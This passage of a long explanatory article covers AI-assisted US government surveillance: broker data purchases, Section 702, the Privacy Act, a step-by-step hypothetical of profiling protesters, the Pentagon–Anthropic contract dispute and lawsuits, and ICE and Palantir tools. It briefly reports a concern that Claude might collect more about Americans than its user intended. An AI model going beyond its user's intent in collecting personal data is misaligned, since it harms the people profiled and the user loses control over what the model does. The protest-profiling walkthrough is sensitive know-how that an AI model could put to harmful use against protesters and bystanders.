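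Other military purchases were more intrusive. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and track where one of them goes. Military customers also got data from X-Mode, a company that paid developers to put its code into apps, including a Muslim prayer app. Five defence bodies bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

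No federal statute plainly forbids the government from buying data from brokers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain data from communications providers, but it does not cover brokers. The Pentagon says the main foreign intelligence law does not cover the purchases either. A 2016 Pentagon manual defines publicly available information to include anything available to the public "by subscription or purchase."

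In 2022, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence set out several reasons government lawyers have given for why *Carpenter* does not apply. They argue that the seller consents, that some of the data is available to any customer, and that intelligence work may be a "special need" outside the ordinary warrant rule. The second reason has some merit, since it would be odd if an advertiser, a newspaper or a hedge fund could buy a file that the FBI could not, although the FBI, unlike those buyers, can arrest people. The panel also wrote that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones "had this effect".

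*Chatrie* weakens the government's case but does not settle the question. Kagan rejected the idea that ordinary phone use exposes a person's movements to the state, and many of the brokers' records come from such use. But Google handed over the data because the police presented a warrant, whereas a broker sells willingly. A lower court could treat the purchase as a way around the warrant rule or as a normal sale that involves no search.

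In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never took it up. Congress did pass a law that month against selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other adversaries, but it did not restrict purchases by American agencies. Montana restricted such purchases by its own officials in 2025. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

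### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, allows agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The law can also "sweep in" the texts, emails and calls of Americans who communicate with a target, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The programme had nearly 300,000 targets at the last count cited by the ACLU and CDT, and it collects hundreds of millions of communications a year.

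An FBI analyst can then search the stored messages for an American by name. Defenders compare this to searching evidence the government already holds lawfully. Critics call it a back door, because reading the same person's email directly would require a warrant. The FBI has abused this power. A court opinion made public in 2023 described searches on 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder.

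A proposal to require warrants for such searches failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Congress renewed the law for two years instead, so the argument returned in the spring of 2026:

- Congress first extended the April deadline by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. ABC News (2026) reported that the bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required written FBI statements about searches on Americans.
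- The bill had no warrant requirement, and the Senate did not take it up. Both chambers passed a 45-day extension on 30 April instead, according to The Washington Times (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has long pushed for warrants, backed it after other senators agreed to seek the declassification of a surveillance court opinion from March, as Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported.
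- Talks then collapsed over Trump's choice of a housing official, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence agencies. The law lapsed at midnight on 12 June for the first time since 2008, according to Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026).

Vance recorded his interview three days later. The lapse had changed very little in practice, because the surveillance court had already approved the programme until March 2027, and that approval remains valid after the statute expires, as the privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explained. Companies must still hand over messages. When Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008, the court ordered it to comply, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

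Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by 20 November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. Existing orders expire on 17 March 2027.

The government's main argument for renewal is that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a good reason to keep the programme, but it does not show that the FBI needs to search for Americans without a warrant, because a warrant rule would not change the collection of foreigners' messages. The better objection to the rule is that investigators often want to search for a name early on, before they have enough evidence to persuade a judge.

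AI complicates the proposal further. A rule about searching for an American by name is written for an analyst who types in the name, but a model summarising a large batch of intercepted messages could bring up Americans nobody had asked about. Congress would have to decide whether that counts as a search for them.

### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974, passed after Watergate, comes closest to a general limit on what federal agencies do with information once they have it. Agencies may keep only personal records that are relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose, must publish a notice describing each system of records, and need a legal ground to share them. One ground is a "routine use", which an agency can largely define in a published notice.

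A stricter provision bars an agency from keeping a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech, worship or protest, unless a statute or the person allows it, or the record is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. Courts sometimes enforce this. In 2019 a federal appeals court ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about the website Antiwar.com and its writers' views.

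But the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and most of its rules apply only to records that an agency retrieves by a name or other personal identifier. Winning damages is also hard. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled against Stanmore Cooper, a pilot whose HIV status one federal agency had disclosed to another, because the Act allows damages only for provable financial loss, not for distress. Most people whose files an agency misuses will have lost no money, and they may never learn of the misuse.

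### Profiling a protest

Suppose a federal agency wants to know who attended a lawful protest of 20,000 people, and a broker's data covers one phone in four.

| Step | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| 1. Buy a month of phone locations for the whole city | No, in the agencies' view |
| 2. List the 5,000 phones that were at the protest | No for bought data; yes if the agency demands the list from Google |
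| 3. See where each phone spends the night and match the address to a name | No, in the agencies' view |
| 4. Have a model combine each name with public posts, property records and other bought data | No |
| 5. Read a protester's private emails | Yes to get them from the provider; no if they are already in the Section 702 data |
| 6. Listen to a protester's calls | Yes, a special court order |

The second step is the strangest because the protesters lose just as much privacy whether the government asks Google for the list or selects the same area in purchased data. After *Chatrie*, asking Google is a search, but on the government's reading, using the purchased data isn't.

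The third step attaches names to the anonymous trails. This used to be tedious, and the ACLU and CDT single it out as work that AI can do at scale and faster than any human. The list would also wrongly include a waiter in a nearby café, journalists covering the march and people who live on the square, and the model would write a profile of each of them, just as it would for the organisers.

The fourth step costs very little. At the $3 per profile that Chen and colleagues measured, 5,000 profiles would cost $15,000. It is also the step that AI changes most and the least regulated. Officials need no warrant to read public posts, and no statute requires one when a model reads the posts of 5,000 people in an afternoon.

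A protester who found out could invoke the Privacy Act, which forbids records of protest attendance unless an exception applies. The agency would probably claim the exception for law enforcement, which would be a weak claim unless someone at the march had broken the law, for example by setting fire to a car. Agencies can usually find some offence at a large protest, but one person's crime would hardly justify keeping 5,000 files.

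She could also cite a 2021 case from Baltimore, where planes had photographed most of the city during the day so that police could trace people's movements. A federal appeals court ruled that using the pictures to follow people was a search, even though each person was in public and appeared only as a dot. The court reasoned that a few location points are enough to identify someone. The case is close to the third step, except that Baltimore's contractor collected its pictures for the police, while the brokers collect data to sell to anyone.

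The hardest part of challenging government surveillance may be getting into court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), protesters challenged the Army's monitoring of political meetings. The Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that they could not sue just because the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking. In 2013 it turned away a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. People whom an agency has secretly profiled will seldom have such proof.

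### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

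Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits or see directly how the department used the model. While the limits were in force, the government gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft terms by email throughout the winter.

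The company gave separate reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Its concern about surveillance was mainly legal. It argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law was not written for this. It also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Five months later, Vance told Bartlett much the same about AI's new surveillance powers.

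Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

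The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that a product is too dangerous to use, while the Act implies that it is essential to the country.

### The sanctions and the lawsuits

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, including non-military business. On 6 March the department ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

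Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. One is a military procurement law, and Anthropic challenged its use before Lin in California. The other is a 2018 act on supply chain security across the government. Challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which reached the opposite result from Lin.

Lin blocked the sanctions provisionally in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that the department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three sanctions. The government had first suggested that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude on military systems,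 then backed away from that. The department had also kept negotiating after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 act to cover the risk that a supplier might "manipulate" its product so that it stopped working as the department wished, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic said it could not turn Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever.

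According to the court, one of the department's stated reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the executive's questions raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

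Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should imply deception because it appears in the act alongside words such as "sabotage", and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She also warned that the company's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

The courts differed partly because of the statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower definition in the procurement law. But the courts also disagreed about why the department acted. Lin thought it was retaliating for criticism, while the appeals judges thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which the First Amendment does not prevent. Lin was considering a wider set of sanctions, including the president's order and the ban on contractors'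 unrelated dealings, which are much harder to explain as a disagreement over a contract.

The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

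Even if Anthropic ultimately wins in court, the Pentagon might not use Claude again. Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that by June the department had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's systems. Neither court decided whether the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support would be lawful.

### Who should set the limits

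The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut funding, but voters did not elect Amodei. Aircraft makers do not choose which targets their planes attack. If every supplier set its own forbidden uses, officers would have to check many sets of rules, some of them vague. A file on a foreign spy network that includes 300 Americans might or might not count as mass surveillance, and the department does not want to settle that with a vendor during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

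Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" uses include using AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, which Congress has never voted to let agencies do. Congress passed the existing laws before this was possible, and government lawyers concluded that the laws allow whatever they do not forbid. Elected officials therefore have not set the limit themselves. Those lawyers also often work in secret. The ACLU and CDT cite the NSA's warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Justice Department lawyers approved in opinions that the public saw only years later.

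The legal scholar Michael Dorf argues that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, but that Anthropic still had good reason to want the limit in writing, according to the summary in Verdict, an online legal magazine. If he is right about the Constitution, the clause would have forbidden only what the law already forbids. Otherwise, it was the main protection Americans had against this use of Claude. The Pentagon can answer that even a redundant clause lets the company argue about what it means. That is a real drawback, but a modest one when the company cannot see how the department uses the model.

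The Pentagon is probably right that a vendor should not have the final say on national surveillance policy. Contract terms are also a poor substitute for legislation, because they stop applying when the government changes supplier. But the department could have upheld that principle without the sanctions by buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Punishing Anthropic for refusing makes the next company less likely to raise the question.

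Anthropic's limit had gaps too. It protected only Americans, and the company was willing to support large-scale surveillance of foreigners. The ACLU and CDT, which supported Anthropic, note press reports that it had not objected to using Claude on data collected under the foreign intelligence law. That data may include Americans' messages collected under Section 702. If the reports are right, Anthropic permitted this use while forbidding the analysis of purchased phone locations, which is a debatable distinction.

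### What other laboratories accepted

Elon Musk's xAI accepted all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. Within hours of Trump's ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which allowed all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns and that the contract reflected them. In early March, after criticism from OpenAI's staff and others, the company and the department added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans that specifically mentioned commercially acquired data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

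OpenAI seems to have obtained in writing much of what Anthropic wanted on purchased data. But the word "intentional" could make OpenAI's clause much weaker. Agencies have often bought or intercepted huge datasets while looking for foreigners, then treated the inclusion of Americans as accidental. The ACLU and CDT describe this as one of the government's standard ways around a limit, and an agency could read OpenAI's clause similarly. A court or an inspector might reject that reading, but only if someone outside the agency learned of it.

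Google reached terms later. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google's contract allowed any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, but Google had no right to veto the government's decisions. This wording is weaker than a prohibition because a customer can use a product for something it was not intended for.

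Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Several technology trade associations, which seldom oppose the Pentagon, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic itself monitors activists. The Fourth Amendment and the Privacy Act bind the government, not private firms, so neither would prohibit such monitoring. Vance's warning covered corporations as well as governments. The accusation bears on how much the public should trust Anthropic to guard against surveillance, but the company's argument about gaps in the law doesn't depend on its own conduct.

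## Vance's other statements and his government's own surveillance

Vance told Bartlett that governments and corporations could use AI to watch people, but he did not name any. He had been more specific between October 2024 and the podcast, when he blamed American officials, foreign adversaries and technology companies in turn. He stopped blaming American officials once he took office.

### Whom Vance feared, and when

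In October 2024, when he was a senator and Trump's running mate, Vance told the comedian Tim Dillon on his podcast that he wanted a smaller federal bureaucracy, partly because officials are sometimes "spying on their fellow citizens" (transcript by The Singju Post, 2024). He then brought up a news report that Chinese hackers had broken into the networks of Verizon and AT&T, partly through systems that dated from the expansion of American surveillance in 2001. He said he did not want Americans spied on, but he thought the back door these systems gave foreign enemies was in some ways more important.

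This is probably his best argument about surveillance, because it holds no matter who is in office. Even if the officials who can read people's messages are honest, thieves can break in through the same system.

By February 2025 Vance was vice president, and his warnings about surveillance had shifted to foreign countries. In the Paris speech, according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said hostile foreign adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and promised that the administration would block them. He warned his hosts about cheap cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian countries. He also worried that "massive players" might use AI to control what people think, but he did not mention surveillance by his own government.

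In the same speech, Vance complained that the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, imposes heavy compliance costs on small firms. Forever Wars' *Connecting Vance's Neo-Nazi Apologia And His Artificial-Intelligence Boosterism*, a critique from the left, took this as proof that he sides with companies that profit from personal data, since the GDPR is one of the few restraints on them. That goes too far, because a person can object to compliance costs and still value privacy. But Vance did not suggest a lighter law that would protect people equally well.

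A year later, in February 2026, Vance told Martha MacCallum of Fox News, "I worry about companies using artificial intelligence to surveil Americans," according to MEAWW's *The worst* (2026). His main example was political bias in Google's search results rather than spying. He added that the White House was "on top of it".

| Date | Occasion | Who does the watching | His remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
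| October 2024 | Tim Dillon's podcast | American officials | A smaller bureaucracy |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit | Foreign adversaries | Keep American AI and chips away from them |
| February 2026 | Fox News | Companies | None, as the White House is "on top of it" |
| June 2026 | *The Diary Of A CEO* | Governments and corporations | None |

After the inauguration, the American government is no longer on the list, and in June 2026 it is included only under the general word "governments". Four statements are not many, and the setting shaped some of them. Dillon had been joking about neighbours ending up on lists, and a speech to foreign leaders is an odd place to criticise the FBI. Still, Vance did not use any of the three later statements to criticise a programme that his own administration runs.

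In late May 2026, less than three weeks before he recorded the podcast, Vance told about 900 graduating cadets at the Air Force Academy that "the thing I worry about most with AI is how it will change warfare". He probably named warfare rather than surveillance because of his audience. He also said that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions, according to NBC News Clone's *Vance warns AI shouldn’t outrank humans in war*. His remarks were awkward for the administration because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about autonomous weapons.

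Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported that by September Vance was saying Americans "should not be scared", three months after he had told Bartlett that surveillance scared him a lot. The two views can be compatible, since a person can be calm about AI in general and afraid of one use of it. In remarks that Rupar (2026) posted, Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their requests to a Trojan horse.

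In Paris he had said much the same about incumbents. The suspicion is reasonable for some rules, since an expensive licence would hurt a start-up more than OpenAI. But the same suspicion is a poor reason to oppose limits on surveillance. A ban on buying people's phone locations, or on refusing service because of an unrelated score, would bind the large companies that hold most of the data.

That same month Vance told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that he sensed "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, he was thinking of a burial ceremony for a retired model, and he called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". He was uneasy about people treating software as a person, which has little to do with surveillance.

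### Votes, Apple and remedies

Vance's record on surveillance law from his two years in the Senate is thin. In December 2023 he was one of 13 senators who voted against a defence bill that extended Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, until April 2024. But the bill also authorised the whole military budget, including aid to Ukraine, which he opposed, so his vote is weak evidence of his views on surveillance.

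Vance did more in a dispute with Britain over encryption. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, and said she had worked on it with Trump and Vance. In October the press reported that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users. Vance thus helped protect Americans' data from a foreign government, in a case that didn't require any American agency to give anything up.

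Vance's proposed remedies mostly address problems other than surveillance. In March 2024 he wrote that "the solution is open source", meaning AI models that anyone can download and change, but he was writing about left-wing bias. Open models give people an alternative to a biased chatbot, but people who want to spy can use them too.

He has also argued for competition. At a Turning Point USA event in Mississippi in October 2025, he said that it is "bad for liberty" when one or two companies dominate a sector, and that he had worked with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren against monopolies (Rev, *Vance Speaks at Turning Point Event*). Competition might help a customer who can switch to a bar that does not use scores, but it does nothing for people whose records a government agency holds. Six competing data brokers may also sell more data than one.

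According to The Atlantic's 21 June profile, it "isn't clear" how Vance's thinking might become policy. That passage introduced a discussion of jobs, but the point applies even more to surveillance, because on jobs he at least had an idea about bargaining.

### Joining up the records

Federal agencies have long kept their records separate because they collected them for different purposes. The tax service has records of where people work, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) has records of its patients' illnesses, and Social Security has nearly everyone's date of birth. On 20 March 2025 Trump signed an order on "eliminating information silos". It requires agencies to give officials they designate full access to unclassified records, remove rules that hinder sharing between agencies, and seek data from state programmes that receive federal money.

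The stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse, which are real problems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Checking benefit rolls against death records is cheap and useful, and intrudes very little on living recipients' privacy.

But officials soon used pooled records to find people to deport, and courts have treated each kind of record differently.

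In April 2025 the tax service agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked about 1.28 million people and received roughly 47,000 addresses. Tax law allows this sharing for some criminal investigations, but the requesting agency must supply an address for the person, which makes it harder to search broadly for people. In November a federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, blocked further sharing. In February 2026 she found that the tax service had broken the law about 42,695 times, in around nine out of ten cases, because ICE's requests lacked proper addresses. That same month an appeals court refused to block the agreement in a separate lawsuit.

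In 2025 the administration gave ICE access to data on Medicaid's roughly 79 million enrollees. More than 20 states sued. Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of their residents' data in August, then ruled in December that ICE could get basic details, such as addresses, about people in the country unlawfully, but not their health records.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Elon Musk had led, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the government admitted in court that DOGE staff had shared data through a server the Social Security Administration had not approved. It also said one of them had signed an agreement with a group that hoped to overturn election results.

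The administration rebuilt an immigration-status database so that states could check their voter rolls against it. Texas checked about 18 million voters in 2025 and announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens", or 0.015 per cent of those checked. In Travis County, which includes Austin, about a quarter of the 97 people flagged had already shown proof of citizenship.

Vance's own argument about the telephone hack also applies to Social Security records. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, said that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without independent security checks. The agency said it knew of no breach, but a complete copy of the population's records is a better target for Chinese hackers than anything Verizon held.

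### What Palantir does

Critics focus on Palantir because its business is combining records. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025) names its two main platforms, Foundry and Gotham. Foundry connects an organisation's databases so that staff can search and analyse them together. Investigators use Gotham to see links between people, places and events.

Agencies hire Palantir to track immigration, find fraud, cut costs and watch for threats to diplomats, according to Parwaz Radio, which also mentions an Army contract worth up to $10 billion. That contract runs for up to ten years. A much smaller contract causes the most alarm. In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help choose whom to deport and track who has left. Palantir expected revenue of about $7.2 billion in 2026, according to LexisNexis, so dropping ImmigrationOS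 would do it little financial harm.

In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the administration's work with Palantir could lead to a master list of personal information on Americans. Palantir called the article "blatantly untrue" and said it "never collects data to unlawfully surveil Americans", according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Review and Literature Guide of Trump's "One Big Beautiful Dataset"*. The review notes that much of the press coverage relied on unnamed sources and that the government had made no formal announcement. The evidence for a single database is therefore weaker than that for the separate transfers that judges have examined.

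However, the denial matters less than who may search the records and for what reason. If an official types in a name and software fetches the person's address from a health file, employer from a tax file and visa history from an immigration file, the official sees the same page whether the records are in one database or three.

Palantir's main defence is that it only supplies tools. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that calling the company a surveillance firm was like "accusing Excel of being a surveillance tool". *President mass surveillance*, VanDowe and Van Bloem's survey of right-leaning media for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, quotes the remark. The comparison is fair in that the customer owns the data. But unlike Microsoft with Excel, Palantir sends engineers to help ICE build a system for finding people to arrest and deport, so it knows what ICE will do with it.

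Palantir seems to accept some of that responsibility. On 6 March 2026, Palantir (2026) wrote to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and said it was concerned about its products' "proximity to potential violations of human rights". According to LexisNexis, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told shareholders that the company's technology ensures officials can see "only what ought to be seen" and keeps logs that expose misuse.

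Those controls help against a clerk who looks up his ex-wife, but they offer little protection when the customer's leaders order the search, because those leaders also decide what their staff should see.

### Faces, phones and posts

Immigration enforcement has gone further than other civilian agencies in using such tools on the street. 404 Media's *Here's What Palantir Is Really Building* discusses ELITE, a Palantir tool for ICE that shows officers a map of where potential targets may live, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be correct. Some addresses come from health records. The use of Medicaid data to find people to arrest drew criticism in January 2026, according to a headline on Fortune's *Surveillance* page.

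Unlike the score in Vance's beer example, ELITE's score rates an address, not a person's character. But if it is wrong, armed officers may go to a stranger's door, and the stranger will not know that they came because of a score.

Mobile Fortify, an app on officers' phones, compares a face with about 200 million government images. People cannot refuse a scan, and the government may keep the photograph for 15 years even if the person is a citizen, according to internal documents that 404 Media published. The size of the collection matters because wrong matches multiply:

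expected wrong matches = images searched × chance that two different faces match

If the chance of two strangers matching were one in a million, a person who was not in the collection would match about 200 people in it. The operator can require closer matches, but the app will then fail to identify more people who are in the collection, especially from blurred street photographs. In an Oregon case, an official testified that the app had produced two different names for one woman in custody, and both were wrong. According to the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, ICE nevertheless told Congress that it treats a match as definitive evidence of immigration status, even when a birth certificate contradicts it.

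Officers have also used face recognition on people watching them. Nicole Cleland, who was following immigration officers in Minnesota in January 2026, said in a court declaration that one of them addressed her by name and told her he had face recognition. Three days later she lost her membership of a programme that speeds travellers through border checks. The timing does not prove a connection, but if there was one, the government took away a travel privilege because of unrelated, lawful conduct.

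In September 2025, ICE bought Webloc, a phone-tracking tool much like the military's Locate X. ICE had said two years earlier that it would stop buying phone location data, after the inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security, found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules. In October 2025, Wired reported that ICE planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media for leads around the clock.

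Homeland Security also unmasks anonymous critics without AI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the department had sent Google, Meta and other companies hundreds of subpoenas, without a judge's signature, asking who ran accounts that criticised or tracked ICE. The department withdrew several after the account owners went to court. The State Department had meanwhile begun searching foreign students' posts. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation because of their pro-Palestinian speech.

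The government says it needs these tools to find people who have no right to be in the country, especially criminals, and to protect officers from attack. Immigration law does authorise it to find and deport people, and an officer with a reliable address is less likely to break down the wrong door. Those reasons are much less persuasive for using the tools on a critic's online account or an observer's face.

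### The safeguards

On 6 June 2026, nine days before Vance recorded the podcast, a presidential memorandum barred the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on American citizens. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly violate its policy, and earlier directives under Trump contained no such limits.

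The memorandum shows that someone in the White House thought about the problem, but it forbids little that was allowed before. Unlawful surveillance was already banned, and the government considers it lawful to buy phone locations and have a model read public posts. The word "unauthorized" adds a rule against officials acting on their own, but it would not stop an approved programme. The ban also covers only citizens, not the green card and visa holders whom immigration officers watch most.

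A 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act offers more practical protection. When federal agencies compare computer records to check benefits, it generally requires them to have a written agreement and to verify the results independently before anyone loses a payment. Matches made for law enforcement are often exempt, so the amendment covers fraud checks better than arrests.

The administration has removed some of the people who enforced such safeguards. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without enough members to open new investigations. That March, Homeland Security made deep cuts to its own civil rights office. Judges have therefore done much of the oversight, but only when someone learned of a programme and could sue.

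### The charge of inconsistency

Tim Dillon, who had laughed with Vance about government spying in 2024, was one of the first to attack the June warning. On 24 June 2026 he told Joe Rogan, the country's most popular podcaster, that Vance and others were engaged in "a little bit of gaslighting". He feared that "in the guise of fighting China, we're going to become China", and gave Palantir's merging of health, tax and criminal records as his example, according to VanDowe and Van Bloem. In steps, the charge goes like this:

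1. Vance says AI surveillance by governments and corporations scares him.
2. His government is expanding such surveillance, with corporations' help.
3. He could restrain it, or at least object.
4. He has done neither.
5. So he either does not mean what he says, or does not act on it.

Critics on the left mostly focus on the second step. The reporter Jason Koebler says in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that hiring contractors is "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". Critics on the right also allege a motive. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon called Vance "a creation of" Peter Thiel's efforts to build a surveillance state, and others had been calling Vance Palantir's president since January.

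Vance has close ties to Thiel, who co-founded Palantir. Thiel employed Vance and gave $15 million to a group that supported his Senate campaign. He also backed Vance's investment firm, Narya Capital, which Thiel's Founders Fund still listed as an affiliate in regulatory filings, according to Fortune (2024). Dwoskin and Zakrzewski reported in *Inside the Powerful Peter Thiel Network That Anointed JD Vance* that Thiel, David Sacks and the Palantir adviser Jacob Helberg all urged Trump in 2024 to choose Vance as his running mate. The campaign group Accountable.US reported in *Vice President Vance Retained Stake in a Venture Capital Fund* (2025) that Vance kept stakes worth up to $1.265 million in venture funds he had helped to manage, and that some of the funds' companies have defence contracts.

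None of this shows that Vance obtained a contract for Palantir. The CIA was an early backer of the company, and ICE was already a customer under Barack Obama. Karp at first supported Kamala Harris in 2024, so he evidently did not think his business depended on Vance. Some of the loudest critics on the right also promote conspiracy theories about the subject, and a few express open antisemitism, which makes them unreliable sources on what Palantir does.

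Joe Kent, a former Trump official, made a better argument on Alex Jones's show in March. The host asked whether a later administration might use Palantir's tools tyrannically, and Kent agreed that handing the federal government a "central node" was very dangerous. Vance ought to find this persuasive, because whoever wins in 2028 will inherit the search tools, the merged records and the photographs.

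### Three replies

Vance's defenders can say that a vice president does not set surveillance policy. The Constitution gives him almost no power of his own beyond breaking ties in the Senate. Trump signed the order on data sharing, and cabinet secretaries run the agencies.

But Vance has used the power he has. On 1 July 2025 he broke a 50–50 tie to pass Trump's tax and spending bill, which gave ICE about $75 billion over several years. The night before, he had written that the rest of the bill was "immaterial compared to the ICE money and immigration enforcement provisions". Some of that money pays for the agency's technology, although the bill was not mainly about surveillance. Vance also has influence inside the White House. In April 2026 he and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the heads of technology companies about the security risks of new AI models, according to NBC News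 Clone. The first reply therefore explains why he could not stop these programmes alone, but it does not explain why he has defended them.

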